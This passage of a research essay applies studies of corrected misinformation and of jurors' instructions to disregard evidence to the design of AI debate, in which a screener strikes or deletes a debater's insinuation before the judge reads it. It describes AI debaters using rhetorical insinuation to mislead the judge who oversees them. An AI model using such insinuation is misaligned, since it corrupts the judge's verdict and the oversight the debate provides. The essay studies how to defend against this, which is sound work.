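Without the correction, students blamed the son about equally often in the implied and explicit versions. The correction reduced blame in both versions, but Rich and Zaragoza found it "much less effective" when the story had only implied his guilt. A second experiment added that police had caught the real thief, which should have filled any gap the correction left in the story, but readers still held on to the implied accusation more than the stated one. A third experiment tested whether the correction was less effective because readers of the implied version found it less believable, and they did not.

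Rich and Zaragoza suggest that readers who have to connect the facts themselves build a richer account of the theft, which is harder to undo. Davies (1997) provides independent support. Participants either devised an explanation for a psychological finding or received one written by another participant. After learning that the finding was invented, those who had devised their own explanation still found it more plausible than the others did.

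Rich and Zaragoza's finding has not held up well with other stories. Connor Desai and Reimers repeated the comparison with the warehouse fire and with a new story about a van crash, in which the false cause was a drunk driver. Among the 115 participants who passed an attention check, the fire story gave the same pattern as before. The correction accounted for 59 percent of the variation in references to the false cause when the story had stated it, but only 14 percent when the story had implied it. The crash story showed no such difference.

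Even the result for the fire story is fragile. Some groups had as few as 11 people, and the group that read the stated claim and its correction also remembered fewer ordinary facts about the fire. This might mean that they paid less attention to the whole report. When Connor Desai analysed all 168 participants with a different statistical model, the difference between implied and stated claims was no longer significant in either story. The table gives that model's estimates of how many of seven inference answers used the false cause:

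| Story | False cause | No correction | Correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Stated | 4.25 | 1.45 | 66% |
| Fire | Implied | 3.45 | 1.56 | 55% |
| Crash | Stated | 4.36 | 0.55 | 87% |
| Crash | Implied | 4.29 | 0.26 | 94% |

Which story people read mattered more than whether it stated or implied the cause. In the crash story, a test had found no alcohol in the driver's system, so the correction ruled out the false cause. The correction in the fire story denied that the paint and gas had been there but offered no proof.

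Connor Desai then ran a larger, preregistered experiment (she had fixed its hypotheses and analysis in advance) in which 248 participants, about 50 in each of five groups, read about a woman found with a head injury. One version of the story stated that a man seen running away had assaulted her, and another only implied it. Connor Desai again found no evidence that the implied claim was harder to correct.

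Reynolds (2020), in *Why Does Misinformation Persist?*, returned to the jewellery theft to find out why an implied accusation might last. He timed how quickly the 538 students in the analysis responded to statements about the son's character and motives. Students for whom such thoughts came quickly tended to believe more strongly in the son's guilt. On a purely memory-based account, that speed should also explain the difference between the implied and stated versions, but it did not.

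Reynolds also asked the students to describe how the son could have been involved. Some reconciled the accusation with the correction, for example by suggesting that he had told friends to steal the jewellery while he was away. In an earlier study, Reynolds had found that the implied version was harder to correct only among people who did not reconcile the two. Those who did could keep believing he was guilty whichever version they had read.

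Although these results do not establish that an insinuation is harder to retract than an accusation, they suggest that how well a correction works depends heavily on what it rules out. This puts a strike at a disadvantage. The corrections in these studies were statements that something did not happen, whereas a strike means only that B should not have made the remark. The second page of the keeper's report might still contain anything. The ruling therefore does not conflict with the judge's suspicion, and the judge needs no story like the one about the son's friends to reconcile them.

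### Why the averages disagree

Meta-analyses of corrected misinformation reach very different results, partly because they don't all measure the same thing. Some compare people who received a correction with people who never saw the misinformation, which corresponds to R, the residual influence. Others compare people who received a correction with people who saw the misinformation but received no correction, which corresponds to E − R, the influence that the correction removes. A small effect in the first comparison means that little influence remains, whereas in the second it means that the correction removed little.

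Two analyses estimate something like R, but their results differ. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples and put the persistence of misinformation after correction at d = 0.75 to 1.06, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. Walter and Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −.05 (p = .045), which converts to a d of about 0.10. If the answers follow a bell curve, the first estimate means that the average corrected person relies on the misinformation more than 77 to 86 percent of people who never heard it do. Under the second estimate, the figure is 54 percent, where 50 percent would mean no residual influence.

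The choice of studies probably explains much of this difference. Chan and colleagues drew on a small set of research reports in which invented stories like the warehouse fire were prominent. People know only what the experimenter tells them about such an event, so one false message can create nearly all of their opinion. Someone who reads a false claim about a vaccine or a politician usually has an opinion already, and the claim and the correction may both change it little. Averages also hide large differences between stories, as the fire and the crash show.

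The other kind of meta-analysis measures the effect of the correction itself. One by Walter and Murphy, summarized by PsyPost (2018), covered 65 studies with 23,604 participants and found a moderate effect. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) used 205 effect sizes from 60,861 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It covers only claims about science, including contested ones on which people may have taken sides before the study. Its result is compatible with the small residual influence in Walter and Tukachinsky, because a correction has little to remove when the misinformation had little effect to begin with.

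A judge in an AI debate is in some ways more like a reader of the warehouse story than like someone with a view on vaccines, because the judge may know nothing about the lighthouse except what the debaters write. This suggests that the larger estimates of R apply. But the judge also reads an opposing case, unlike the typical reader of a warehouse story. Chan and colleagues also report that misinformation persisted more strongly when people had generated reasons to support it, and an insinuation requires the judge to do something very similar.

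### Retracted claims about a person

B's remark also makes A look evasive, and impressions of people seem easier to repair than beliefs about events. In an experiment by Ecker and Rodricks, participants read mostly neutral facts about a university student, along with a report that he had slapped his girlfriend. When the researchers retracted the report, participants' impressions of him recovered completely.

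Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, tested whether this would hold if the false report fitted with other information about the person. Four earlier experiments by some of the same researchers had found no continued influence from the retracted report, but participants had rated the person again after each new fact, which may have drawn their attention to the retraction. In the new experiments, participants gave a single rating at the end.

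Participants read 27 statements about a man named John. In the first experiment, one statement said he had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and another said he and his own wife had seen a marriage therapist. Of three groups of about 100 people, one read the accusation and its retraction, one read only the accusation, and one read a neutral statement in its place. These are the groups needed to estimate E and R. Across three such experiments with different accusations, the retracted claim continued to affect impressions in one and had no detectable effect in the other two.

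The exceptions in earlier work mostly involve people about whom readers already had expectations. Mickelberg and colleagues cite a study by Thorson in which a false report that a politician had taken money from a convicted felon continued to hurt opinions of him after it was corrected, but only among supporters of the opposing party. In another study, a mistaken psychiatric diagnosis continued to affect judgments of a patient after it was retracted.

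Judges have no party loyalty to debater A, so if B's remark makes A seem evasive, their opinion of A may well recover once the remark is struck. But they have to decide when the lighthouse changed its lamp, and the remark affects that decision mainly by suggesting what the unquoted page contains. Continued influence appears more consistently in beliefs like this, about evidence and events, than in opinions of a person.

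### When it is reasonable to go on believing

*The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen, 2020) argues that it can be rational to remain influenced by a claim after it is retracted. A report and its retraction are two conflicting pieces of testimony, and a sensible person weighs them by how reliable each source seems. If the source of the report seems more credible, some of its influence should remain. A judge who is still influenced by a struck remark may therefore be reasoning well.

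The argument can be put in terms of odds. Let L₁ be how many times more likely the first report is if the claim is true than if it is false, and let L₂ be the same ratio for the retraction. If the two sources are independent,

odds after both = odds before × L₁ × L₂

Suppose a reader of the warehouse story thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that stored chemicals caused the fire. A trusted inspector reports chemicals in the closet, with L₁ = 8, and the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. Then a less trusted company spokesman denies it, with L₂ = 1/4, and the odds fall to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. The reader has updated correctly and still thinks chemicals are a more likely cause than at the start. With these invented numbers, the inspector's report would lose all its influence only if the spokesman were equally credible, so that L₂ were 1/8.

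Some of the evidence fits this account. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, and better when the original source makes the correction. An inspector who withdraws his own report takes away the reason for believing it. People also often doubt the correction. Reynolds notes that participants in Rich and Zaragoza's third experiment who remembered the correction rated their belief in it at an average of only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 6.

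Rationality probably doesn't explain everything, though. In the fire story that Connor Desai and Reimers used, the same fire chief who had reported the paint and gas withdrew the report and apologized, but readers still used the report. Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen also tested 101 people. Many accepted the assumptions under which continued influence is rational, but very few updated their beliefs as the model requires.

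The formula gives a different result for a strike than for a retraction. If the screener rules only on whether the remark is proper, the ruling is equally likely whatever the second page contains, so L₂ is 1. Anything the judge reasonably learned from the remark is therefore as well supported after the strike as before, but the rules of the debate still require the judge to disregard it.

In the lighthouse case, B would probably have quoted anything useful on the second page, so L₁ for the remark is no greater than 1. A judge who moved towards B because of the remark was already wrong to do so before the ruling, and the ruling gives the judge no fact that would reveal the mistake. A judge who obeys the strike does lose some accuracy on the question if the remark carried information, such as a true hint about a document that B had no space left to quote.

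## What an instruction to disregard achieves

The screener in the lighthouse debate rules a remark out of bounds without showing that it is false, as trial judges often do. Since the 1950s, researchers have tested such rulings on mock jurors, people who read, hear or watch an invented trial and give a verdict. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and 175 statistical tests. They found that inadmissible evidence, which the rules of the court exclude, still moved verdicts in the direction it pointed after jurors were told to disregard it. The effect was small on average but "quite robust".

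Instructions to disregard evidence against the defendant reduced its influence more when the trial judge explained that the evidence was unreliable, hearsay (a report of what somebody said outside court) or irrelevant to the case than when the trial judge gave no reason or said only that it came from an illegal source.

Steblay and colleagues also found that evidence gains influence when a lawyer objects to it and the trial judge admits it anyway, presumably because the dispute draws attention to it. If debater A objected to B's remark and a screener let the remark stand, the objection might help B.

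### How much of the effect an instruction removes

In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) included the three groups needed to calculate what share of an effect an instruction removes. They asked 1,432 people in the United States to imagine that they were on jury duty. The participants listened to about five minutes of evidence about Jason Wells, an invented employee accused of stealing $5,200 from his company's safe. Six items pointed towards guilt and six towards innocence. Some participants also learned of a phone call, recorded without a warrant, in which Wells admitted taking the money.

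The published odds ratios convert to these conviction rates:

| What participants heard | Found Wells guilty | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% | – |
| Wiretap, no ruling | 94% | – |
| Wiretap, plain instruction to disregard it | 82% | 31% |
| Wiretap, instruction explaining that it violated Wells's constitutional rights | 83% | 30% |
| Wiretap, instruction admitting that disregarding it is hard and asking for an effort | 75% | 51% |
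| Wiretap, instruction and a bonus for reaching the verdict of people who never heard it | 75% | 49% |

The exposure effect, E, was 38 percentage points. Every instruction reduced it, but the residual influence, R, still ranged from 19 to 26 points. Some participants could earn a 50-cent bonus if their verdict matched the majority in the group without the wiretap, yet the wiretap still had about half its effect on them. Fifty cents is a weak motive, but this result suggests that some of them wanted to set the confession aside and could not.

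The ranking of the four instructions is uncertain. Each group had fewer than 90 people, so chance could easily produce a gap of seven or eight points between two of them. Engel and colleagues also tested the group without the wiretap in the first of five waves, the group with no ruling in the fourth and the groups given instructions in the fifth, and they recruited the later participants partly by political leaning. The share of the effect that each instruction removed also depends on the scale, because a conviction rate of 94 percent can hardly rise. In log-odds, the plain instruction removed 49 percent of the effect instead of 31.

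A recorded confession is also much stronger evidence than a hint about an unquoted page, and people may find it harder to set aside.

### Unreliable or merely forbidden

In *Inadmissible testimony, instructions to disregard, and the jury*, Kassin and Sommers (1997) gave 81 mock jurors a trial, varying only the trial judge's ruling on a wiretap recording. The trial judge either admitted it, excluded it as unreliable or excluded it as illegally obtained. In both exclusion cases, the trial judge told the jurors to disregard the recording. They discounted it when it was excluded as unreliable, but much less when it was excluded as illegally obtained.

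Kassin and Sommers called their explanation for this the just verdict hypothesis. *Judicial Instructions and the Juror's Ability to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Hougham, 2011) describes it as the idea that jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and use any information that seems relevant and accurate. A murder weapon found in the defendant's house is just as incriminating if the police search was illegal, so a juror who ignored it would expect to reach a worse verdict.

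This experiment is small, with 81 people spread over several versions of the trial. But the meta-analysis found the same difference between kinds of reason, and in the Wells case an appeal to constitutional rights worked no better than a plain instruction. However, in Pickel (1995), one of 33 published mock-juror experiments listed in Sklansky's *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), jurors disregarded a prior conviction only when the trial judge did not explain the law behind the ruling. A legal explanation may teach jurors the rule without making the evidence seem any less informative.

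A screener could strike B's remark about the keeper's report for either kind of reason. One ruling might be that debaters may not comment on pages they have not quoted. If the judge already suspects that the second page helps B, obeying this ruling would seem to make a correct verdict less likely. The just verdict hypothesis predicts that the judge will keep using the remark, especially if the developer pays for correct verdicts.

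Another ruling might read: "B can see the second page and had room to quote it but did not, so the remark does not support either date." This ruling, which the screener can write without having read the page, gives the judge a reason to think the remark never had any value as evidence.

The explanation has to be true, however. If B had no space left to quote, the remark might be an honest hint, and judges might resist a ruling that it was worthless. Software can count the characters a debater has left, so a screener could at least check this before giving the explanation.

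### Trial judges as their own screeners

People with legal training may be better than jurors at disregarding information. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested this in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* by giving trial judges cases that contained information they were not supposed to use.

The article divides rules of evidence into two categories. Intrinsic rules exclude relevant information because leaving it out makes the verdict more accurate. For example, an American federal rule excludes evidence whose value as proof is too small to justify the confusion or prejudice it causes. Extrinsic rules exclude information for some other purpose, whatever the effect on accuracy. For example, lawyer-client privilege keeps conversations between lawyers and clients out of court so that clients can speak freely. In an AI debate, a ban on insinuation would be intrinsic, while a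 ban on repeating private details about a living person would be extrinsic.

The just verdict hypothesis does not fully explain how the trial judges behaved. It predicts that people will obey intrinsic rules fairly well and extrinsic rules badly. As it predicts, the judges failed to disregard a privileged conversation and a demand disclosed in settlement talks. But they also failed to disregard a plaintiff's criminal record, which courts exclude largely because it misleads. Nor did they disregard the sexual history of an alleged rape victim or information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing.

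On the other hand, they managed to disregard information that the authorities had obtained by violating a defendant's right to counsel. The rule against using such information protects a right and has little to do with accuracy. They also ignored the results of a search when deciding whether the police had had probable cause to conduct it, although a successful search easily looks justified in hindsight.

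Wistrich and colleagues point out that trial judges probably understand and respect the purposes of extrinsic rules better than jurors do. This might explain the result about the right to counsel, but not why the same judges failed to disregard the privileged conversation. When they failed, the information affected their decisions even if they had ruled it inadmissible themselves. These experiments suggest that recognizing improper information, and even ruling against it, does not stop a person from using it. A developer who asks the judge of an AI debate to identify and discount insinuations, instead of using a separate screener, may therefore not prevent them from affecting the decision.

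### Why people use what they should disregard

The just verdict hypothesis concerns people who could disregard the evidence but see no good reason to. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) discusses two other explanations for why people don't disregard it, reactance and ironic processes.

Reactance is the urge to win back a freedom that somebody has restricted. Jurors told to disregard a piece of evidence may give it extra weight to assert their independence, particularly when the trial judge is forceful. A University of Chicago jury project found a result of this kind in the 1950s. Mock jurors awarded damages after a car accident, and some learned that the defendant had insurance. They awarded more when the trial judge told them to disregard the insurance than when it was mentioned without objection. Reactance would explain this result, but the instruction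 may simply have drawn attention to the insurance.

Daniel Wegner, who also worked on the study of innuendo in headlines, proposed the theory of ironic processes. To keep a thought out of mind, a person has to keep checking whether it has returned. This checking takes little effort, but pushing the thought away takes a lot. When people are tired or busy, they keep checking but fail to push the thought away, so it comes back more strongly than if they had never tried to suppress it. Jurors are busy following evidence, arguments and a long list of instructions, and a judge of an AI debate is busy following two systems as they argue about something the judge cannot verify.

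Another explanation draws on Pennington and Hastie, who found that jurors organize evidence into a story, which then affects how they interpret each item. In the lighthouse debate, a judge who suspects that the second page of the keeper's report supports 1931 will tend to read the 1931 invoice as recording a first installation rather than a replacement. After the screener strikes B's remark, the invoice stays in the transcript, and the judge may still read it the way the remark suggested. This resembles the continued influence effect, except that the remark has also changed how the judge interprets evidence that nobody struck.

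Sklansky replies that instructions may still work under the story model, because jurors who revise their stories as new evidence arrives should also be able to revise them when an item is struck. That is plausible, but a judge can revise their reading of the invoice only after noticing that it depended on the remark.

Research has not settled how much each process contributes, and a screener who wanted to counter all of them would have to combine precautions. Reactance is a reason to explain a ruling and avoid a commanding tone. The theory of ironic processes is a reason not to tell judges to put a remark out of their minds. If a remark has become part of a story, asking the judge to reread the remaining evidence may help.

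### Correcting too much

Engel and colleagues expected a criminal record to bias people against Wells. They tried five versions, in which a co-worker or a police officer reported earlier crimes or suspicions, and none raised the conviction rate significantly. In one version, a co-worker mentioned that Wells had been convicted of trying to break into an apartment. Of the participants who heard this with no ruling, 53 percent found him guilty, compared with 56 percent of those who heard nothing about his past.

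When the trial judge said that such information is hard to disregard but asked jurors to try, only 40 percent found him guilty. R was therefore about −16 points, an overcorrection. The difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons in the study. Sklansky lists a similar result by Freedman and colleagues (1998), in which pretrial news coverage did not raise the conviction rate, but coverage combined with an instruction to disregard it lowered the rate slightly.

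In both experiments, the information had no measurable effect to begin with. A strong instruction implies that listeners have absorbed a bias and should compensate for it, and people who have absorbed none may compensate anyway. This explanation is a guess, since neither result is firm. A screener cannot tell which judges were swayed by B's remark and which ignored it. If the explanation is right, the same forceful ruling might leave some influence on a judge who was swayed and turn a judge who ignored the remark against B without good reason.

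### Instructions that work imperfectly

Many lawyers regard instructions to disregard as a pretence. The Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that all practising lawyers know the idea that such instructions work is "unmitigated fiction". Sklansky thinks the evidence does not support this view, and makes two distinctions that also apply to AI debates.

When trial judges strike evidence, they ask jurors to leave it out of their reasoning, not to forget it, which nobody can do on command. All legal rules assume that people can do something similar, since they tell a decision-maker which facts count and which do not. An instruction that removes only half of a bias is still useful, although it does not restore the verdict that jurors would have reached without the evidence.

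His 33 experiments gave very mixed results. Jurors followed the instruction completely in some and ignored it in others, and in still others it backfired. Jurors in one study disregarded illegal evidence only when the charge was serious. In another, an elaborate instruction worked and a minimal one did not. Even experiments with similar designs often produced different results.

Sklansky argues that flaws in the experiments tend to make instructions look less effective than they are. Some researchers had no comparison group that heard the evidence without a ruling, so they could not tell whether the instruction reduced the evidence's effect. Others treated the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof of no difference. Most did not let jurors deliberate. Some of the instructions hardly made sense. In one experiment that appeared to show an instruction backfiring, the lawyer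 objected that a police stakeout did not "legally extend" to what the officer had seen the defendant do.

*Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts* (Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan, 1981) reports an experiment with the opposite problem. The 288 mock jurors watched a videotaped trial. Inadmissible evidence in the defendant's favour made them less likely to convict, but inadmissible evidence against him did not make them more likely to. They may have disregarded the evidence against him, or it may have been unpersuasive. It is unclear which, because no group heard that evidence without a ruling.

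Researchers have also misreported favourable results. In an experiment at the London School of Economics, a prior conviction for a similar crime made jurors more likely to convict, and an instruction to disregard it removed the effect entirely in both a rape case and a theft case. Later authors wrote that the instruction had worked in only one of the cases, only slightly, or not at all. A legal brief reproduced in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* similarly misrepresents Sklansky by quoting his statement that instructions do not work, which he wrote as a summary of the view he was about to attack.

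The Wells experiment supports his position, as all four instructions worked in part. But his standard for success may be too lenient for AI debate. He asks whether the remaining errors are large compared with the other imperfections of a jury trial. A developer who trains debaters on thousands of verdicts also has to worry about small errors if they always favor the side that insinuates.

One of his criticisms bears on how to question a judge. Some experimenters asked jurors whether they believed the defendant was guilty, and others asked how they would vote. Kerwin and Shaffer (1994) compared the two questions and found that, in groups that deliberated, an instruction to disregard changed the jurors' verdicts but not their beliefs. People can evidently follow a rule about how to decide while still holding beliefs based on the excluded evidence.

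The judge of an AI debate may have to choose a winner or report a belief. Michael and colleagues rewarded debaters according to the probability the judge gave each answer, which is a report of belief. A judge who disregarded a struck remark when choosing a winner might still report a probability that the remark had raised. Asking which answer the remaining transcript supports better might make the instruction easier to follow, but the judge would no longer be saying simply which answer is true.

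### Four additions to the standard instruction

Sandberg and colleagues looked for something that would make the standard instruction work better. Their participants read about a man charged with second-degree murder after he shot someone in a bar fight. He claimed self-defence, no witness could confirm it, and the physical evidence fitted either account. The inadmissible evidence was an old criminal conviction. In the first experiment, all 322 participants read an instruction to disregard the conviction, and the researchers added some, all or none of the following:

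- The defence lawyer's closing argument raised suspicion by asking why the prosecution had mentioned the old conviction at all, and suggested that its case was weak.
- The trial judge gave a substantive reason, which was that the conviction was too old and that older convictions are less relevant.
- Participants committed themselves, before reading the trial, to disregarding any inadmissible evidence.
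- Participants gave advice, also before the trial, on how future jurors could disregard such evidence.

The suspicion came from two experiments by Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson (1997). When the researchers gave jurors reason to question why someone had released or introduced the forbidden information, conviction rates fell to about the level among jurors who had never heard it. The substantive reason came from Kassin and Sommers. The other two additions came from research on selling. Car buyers who have agreed to a low price tend to still buy after the price rises, and customers become more willing to buy from a company that asks for their advice.

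Each of the four additions was either present or absent, which made 16 combinations with about 20 people in each. Because about half of the participants received each addition, this factorial design let the researchers use all 322 people to estimate each effect. None of the additions had a detectable effect by itself. The estimated effect of the substantive reason, which has the best support elsewhere, was slightly in the wrong direction (p = .19).

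Only one of the 15 effects in the analysis was significant, the interaction of all four additions (p = .03). Sandberg and colleagues reported that 48 percent of participants acquitted with no additions and 60 percent with all four, and concluded that using all four was the best choice.

The mathematics does not support that conclusion. Their model predicts the log-odds of an acquittal from four variables, x₁ to x₄, and from every product of these variables. In the coding they used, x is normally +1 when an addition is present and −1 when it is absent. The significant term is

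b × x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄, with b = 0.25

The product of the four variables is 1 when all four additions are present and also when all four are absent, because (−1)⁴ is 1. The term therefore raises acquittals equally in both groups and cannot show that using all four additions works better than using none. With the published coefficients, the model gives an acquittal rate of about 60 percent with all four additions and about 54 percent with none. That difference of five or six points is far too small to distinguish from chance with 20 people in each group. The reported 48 percent appears to be the model's average over all 16 groups. Even if no addition had any effect, 15 independent tests would produce at least one significant result 54 percent of the time.

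The second experiment tested the package directly, on 624 new participants in four groups:

| What participants read | Participants | Found guilty |
|---|---|---|
| No prior conviction | 161 | 43.5% |
| Prior conviction, no objection | 152 | 44.7% |
| Prior conviction, standard instruction | 155 | 46.5% |
| Prior conviction, standard instruction and all four additions | 156 | 37.2% |

The conviction rate was 9.3 percentage points lower with the package than with the standard instruction. This difference is significant only in a one-tailed test (p = .049), which counts a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted. They had registered the prediction in advance, but the ordinary two-tailed test gives p = .098, and a test of all four groups together found no significant difference (p = .371). They also write that people who received the standard instruction were 1.47 times more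 likely to convict, but 1.47 is the ratio of the odds, and the conviction rate in that group was 1.25 times as high.

A more basic problem is that the prior conviction had almost no influence on the verdicts. E was only about one point, so participants had almost nothing to disregard. The residual influence, R, was 3 points after the standard instruction and −6.3 points after the package. If the package had merely helped people disregard the conviction, R would have been close to zero. Instead, participants who received the package convicted less often than people who had never read about the conviction. This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it suggests that the package made people more lenient or more cautious in general.

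Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that the conviction had no significant effect and recommend using more persuasive evidence in future. They also used no attention checks, and participants spent about eight minutes on the second experiment. The wiretap in the Wells case had an exposure effect of 38 points and would have been a much better test of the package.

### A ruling for the lighthouse debate

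The ruling below uses all four additions. Nobody has tested it, or any of its parts, in an AI debate. The commitment and the advice come before the judge starts reading:

> The screener may strike a remark from this debate. Do you agree to decide without relying on any struck remark? What would you advise a future judge who finds this difficult?

The rest appears beside the remark after the screener has struck it:

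> The screener has struck the last sentence of B's final turn. B could read the whole report and had room to quote from any page, but quoted nothing from the page that sentence mentions, so the sentence supports neither date. Ask yourself why a debater who wants to win would mention a page without quoting it. You do not have to forget the sentence, but please leave it out of your reasons for choosing an answer, and do not count the strike against B's answer. Before you decide, reread the quotations from the report and the invoice.

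The second paragraph goes beyond what Sandberg and colleagues tested. It is meant to prevent overcorrection and to have the judge return to evidence whose interpretation the remark may have affected, without requiring the judge to suppress a thought.

Of the four additions, the substantive reason has the best support, which comes from the meta-analysis and from Kassin and Sommers. The commitment and the advice have little support outside sales research, but they take almost no effort to include and do not mention any particular remark.

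The question about B's motive is the riskiest part. In court, only the opposing lawyer may raise such suspicion, because a trial judge has to appear impartial. Here, debater A has no turn left, so the screener asks the question and may seem to take A's side. The protocol could instead give A one extra sentence after a strike, though A might use it to insinuate something about B. The question also works against the request not to hold the strike against B, since a judge who wonders about B's motives may doubt the genuine quotation from the invoice.

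## Transcript designs that keep insinuations from the judge

All the rulings discussed so far ask people to disregard something they have already read or heard. A live trial can't avoid this, because the jury hears a lawyer's question at the same moment as the trial judge. In an AI debate, a screener can remove B's remark before the judge opens the transcript, so the judge never has to disregard it. However, this also makes the screener's mistakes harder to notice, because the judge can't object to the removal of a sentence they never saw.

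### From draft to transcript

Screening is simplest when both debaters write at the same time, as they do in the experiments by Khan and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues. A round could go like this:

1. Both debaters submit a draft without seeing the other's.
2. Software compares the quotations with the source documents and counts the words.
3. The screener checks each sentence against written rules, then passes it, cuts it, or returns it to the debater and names the rule it breaks.
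4. The debater may rewrite a returned sentence once. If the new version also breaks a rule, the screener cuts it.
5. The opponent and the judge receive the approved turns. The drafts and rulings go into a log that the judge cannot open.

Debater A reads only the approved text, so A cannot reveal what the screener cut by replying to it. The limit of one rewrite matters because a debater with unlimited attempts could keep rewording an insinuation until the screener missed it.

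Researchers already use parts of this procedure to control the quality of debates. Khan and colleagues asked their debaters for about 100 words per argument and rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Liu and colleagues had an AI model grade each detective debate against a rubric adapted from competitive debating, then regenerated failed debates using the grader's feedback until both sides passed.

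The altered debates that shifted human verdicts by 8.6 points had all passed this check, so a general quality check evidently doesn't remove rhetorical devices. A screener looking for them might do better, because this rubric measured how well the sides debated and the researchers wanted the devices to remain.

A screener needs narrower rules. Three possible rules for the lighthouse debate are:

- A debater who refers to a page must quote from it.
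- A debater may criticize the opponent's choice of quotations only by quoting what the opponent left out.
- The last turn may discuss only pages that somebody has already quoted.

Liu and colleagues barred their debaters from introducing new evidence in rebuttals, and the third rule extends that ban. The sentence "One wonders why my opponent avoids the second page" breaks all three rules.

### Four ways to show the same turn

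Suppose that B's last turn also contains a genuine argument, which is that the 1931 invoice includes a fitting and a replacement lamp would not need one. The screener objects only to the two sentences about the keeper's report. The judge might then see any of these:

| Display | B's last turn |
|---|---|
| Struck text left visible | A replacement lamp would not need a new fitting. ~~The keeper's report has two pages. One wonders why my opponent avoids the second page.~~ |
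| Marked gap | A replacement lamp would not need a new fitting. *The screener removed two sentences here.* |
| Silent deletion | A replacement lamp would not need a new fitting. |
| Rewritten turn | A replacement lamp would not need a new fitting. The second page of the keeper's report does not mention the lamp. |

If the struck text stays visible, the judge reads the whole accusation and sees that it breaks a rule. The judge can then object if the screener has struck a sound argument by mistake, but may also use the text despite the mark. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to trust them. Those judges were models from 2023, and people may respond to such marks differently.

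When a marked gap replaces the accusation, the judge can't read the accusation but still learns that B broke a rule, roughly how much text is missing, and where it was. Since the gap follows the argument about the fitting, one judge might guess that B had more evidence about the fitting and lost it on a technicality, which would help B. Another might guess that B had lied, which would hurt B. Like an insinuation, the gap can then sway the judge without providing any evidence about when the lighthouse changed its lamp.

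After a silent deletion, the judge can infer nothing from the text as long as it still reads smoothly. A short turn might reveal the deletion, for example if it has 60 words when debaters usually write about 100, but the screener could let B fill the space with another argument. The developer should tell judges in advance that a screener edits the debates, because otherwise it is deceiving them. Some judges will then wonder what is missing, but a general notice, unlike a marked gap, gives them no reason to suspect one side more than the other.

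The rewritten turn in the table is the most informative, because B has replaced the hint with a claim about the page. But B does not want to make that claim, so B would probably drop the subject, leaving the same transcript as a silent deletion. Or B might write, "My opponent has quoted only the first page of the report." This sounds neutral but hints at much the same thing, so the screener has to apply the rules as strictly to the new version as to the old one. If the screener writes the replacement instead, the judge may credit B with an argument that B never made, or blame B for a clumsy one.

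Silent deletion therefore seems best for a remark with no legitimate content. Rewriting suits a sentence that mixes an insinuation with a real argument, since deleting the sentence would also remove the argument.

### Trials edited on videotape

In the 1970s, some American courts removed inadmissible testimony before the jury could hear it. *Prerecorded Videotape Trials* (McCrystal, 1977) describes a procedure in which the lawyers recorded all testimony in advance, the trial judge edited the tape in chambers, and the jury watched the result without breaks for legal argument. McCrystal was a trial judge in Sandusky, Ohio, where the first such trial took place in November 1971.

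According to Miller and Fontes in *Real Versus Reel*, the camera operator noted the time whenever a lawyer objected during recording. The trial judge later watched each disputed passage, ruled on it, and noted where any inadmissible testimony began and ended. When the tape reached that point in court, the operator muted the sound and sometimes blanked the screen, so jurors could tell that something was missing. A clean cut, the equivalent of a silent deletion, leaves almost no visible break, but courts did not use it because it took too much time and money. It also raised a fear of tampering, so Miller and Fontes suggested making such cuts in front of the trial judge and both lawyers, then locking the tape away until the trial. In an AI debate, the log of drafts and rulings could guard against tampering if both developers and outside auditors could inspect it.

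Miller and Fontes, who studied communication at Michigan State University, also tested whether the method of editing affects jurors. Their participants were 147 people on jury duty who believed the case was real. They watched a 90-minute civil trial in which a bank accused a man of wrongfully taking its money. One group saw the full tape, with six pieces of inadmissible testimony. For the other four groups, the researchers removed that testimony in different ways:

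- a clean cut
- a black screen for as long as the testimony lasted
- a black screen while the operator wound the tape forward
- the picture without the sound

Jurors found the clean cut no more distracting than the unedited tape, but they found the other three methods more distracting. In a master's thesis on the same experiment, *The Effect of Differing Editing Techniques on Juror Responses*, Kaminski (1977) reports that the silent picture was the most distracting method and advises against it. Jurors who watched it could see people talking and knew they were missing something. A transcript that keeps A's reply to a deleted remark would similarly show the judge that something was missing.

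The editing method had no detectable effect on verdicts or on how much jurors remembered, but this does not show that visible gaps are harmless. Hearing the inadmissible testimony did not detectably change verdicts either, so the experiment found no influence for editing to remove. With only 24 to 36 people in each group, it could also have missed a moderate effect.

The jurors rated the bank's lawyer as more credible after the unedited tape than after any of the four edited tapes. Miller and Fontes suspect that editing itself may lower credibility, perhaps because jurors become curious about what was removed and try to work it out. But the clean cut also lowered the rating, although it left little for jurors to notice. All four edited tapes lacked the six pieces of testimony, so that loss could explain the lower ratings. It is plausible that people fill a gap with guesses, but this experiment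 does not establish it.

Another of their experiments shows that jurors may discuss inadmissible testimony even when told to disregard it, which cutting it beforehand would prevent. Fifteen mock juries watched the bank trial with the testimony left in and heard the trial judge tell them to disregard it. Hidden cameras recorded eight of these juries discussing it anyway. The verdicts of all 15 were almost the same as those of 15 other juries that never heard the testimony, but 25 of the 30 juries found for the defendant, so the testimony had little chance to make a difference.

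### Withholding information from forensic examiners

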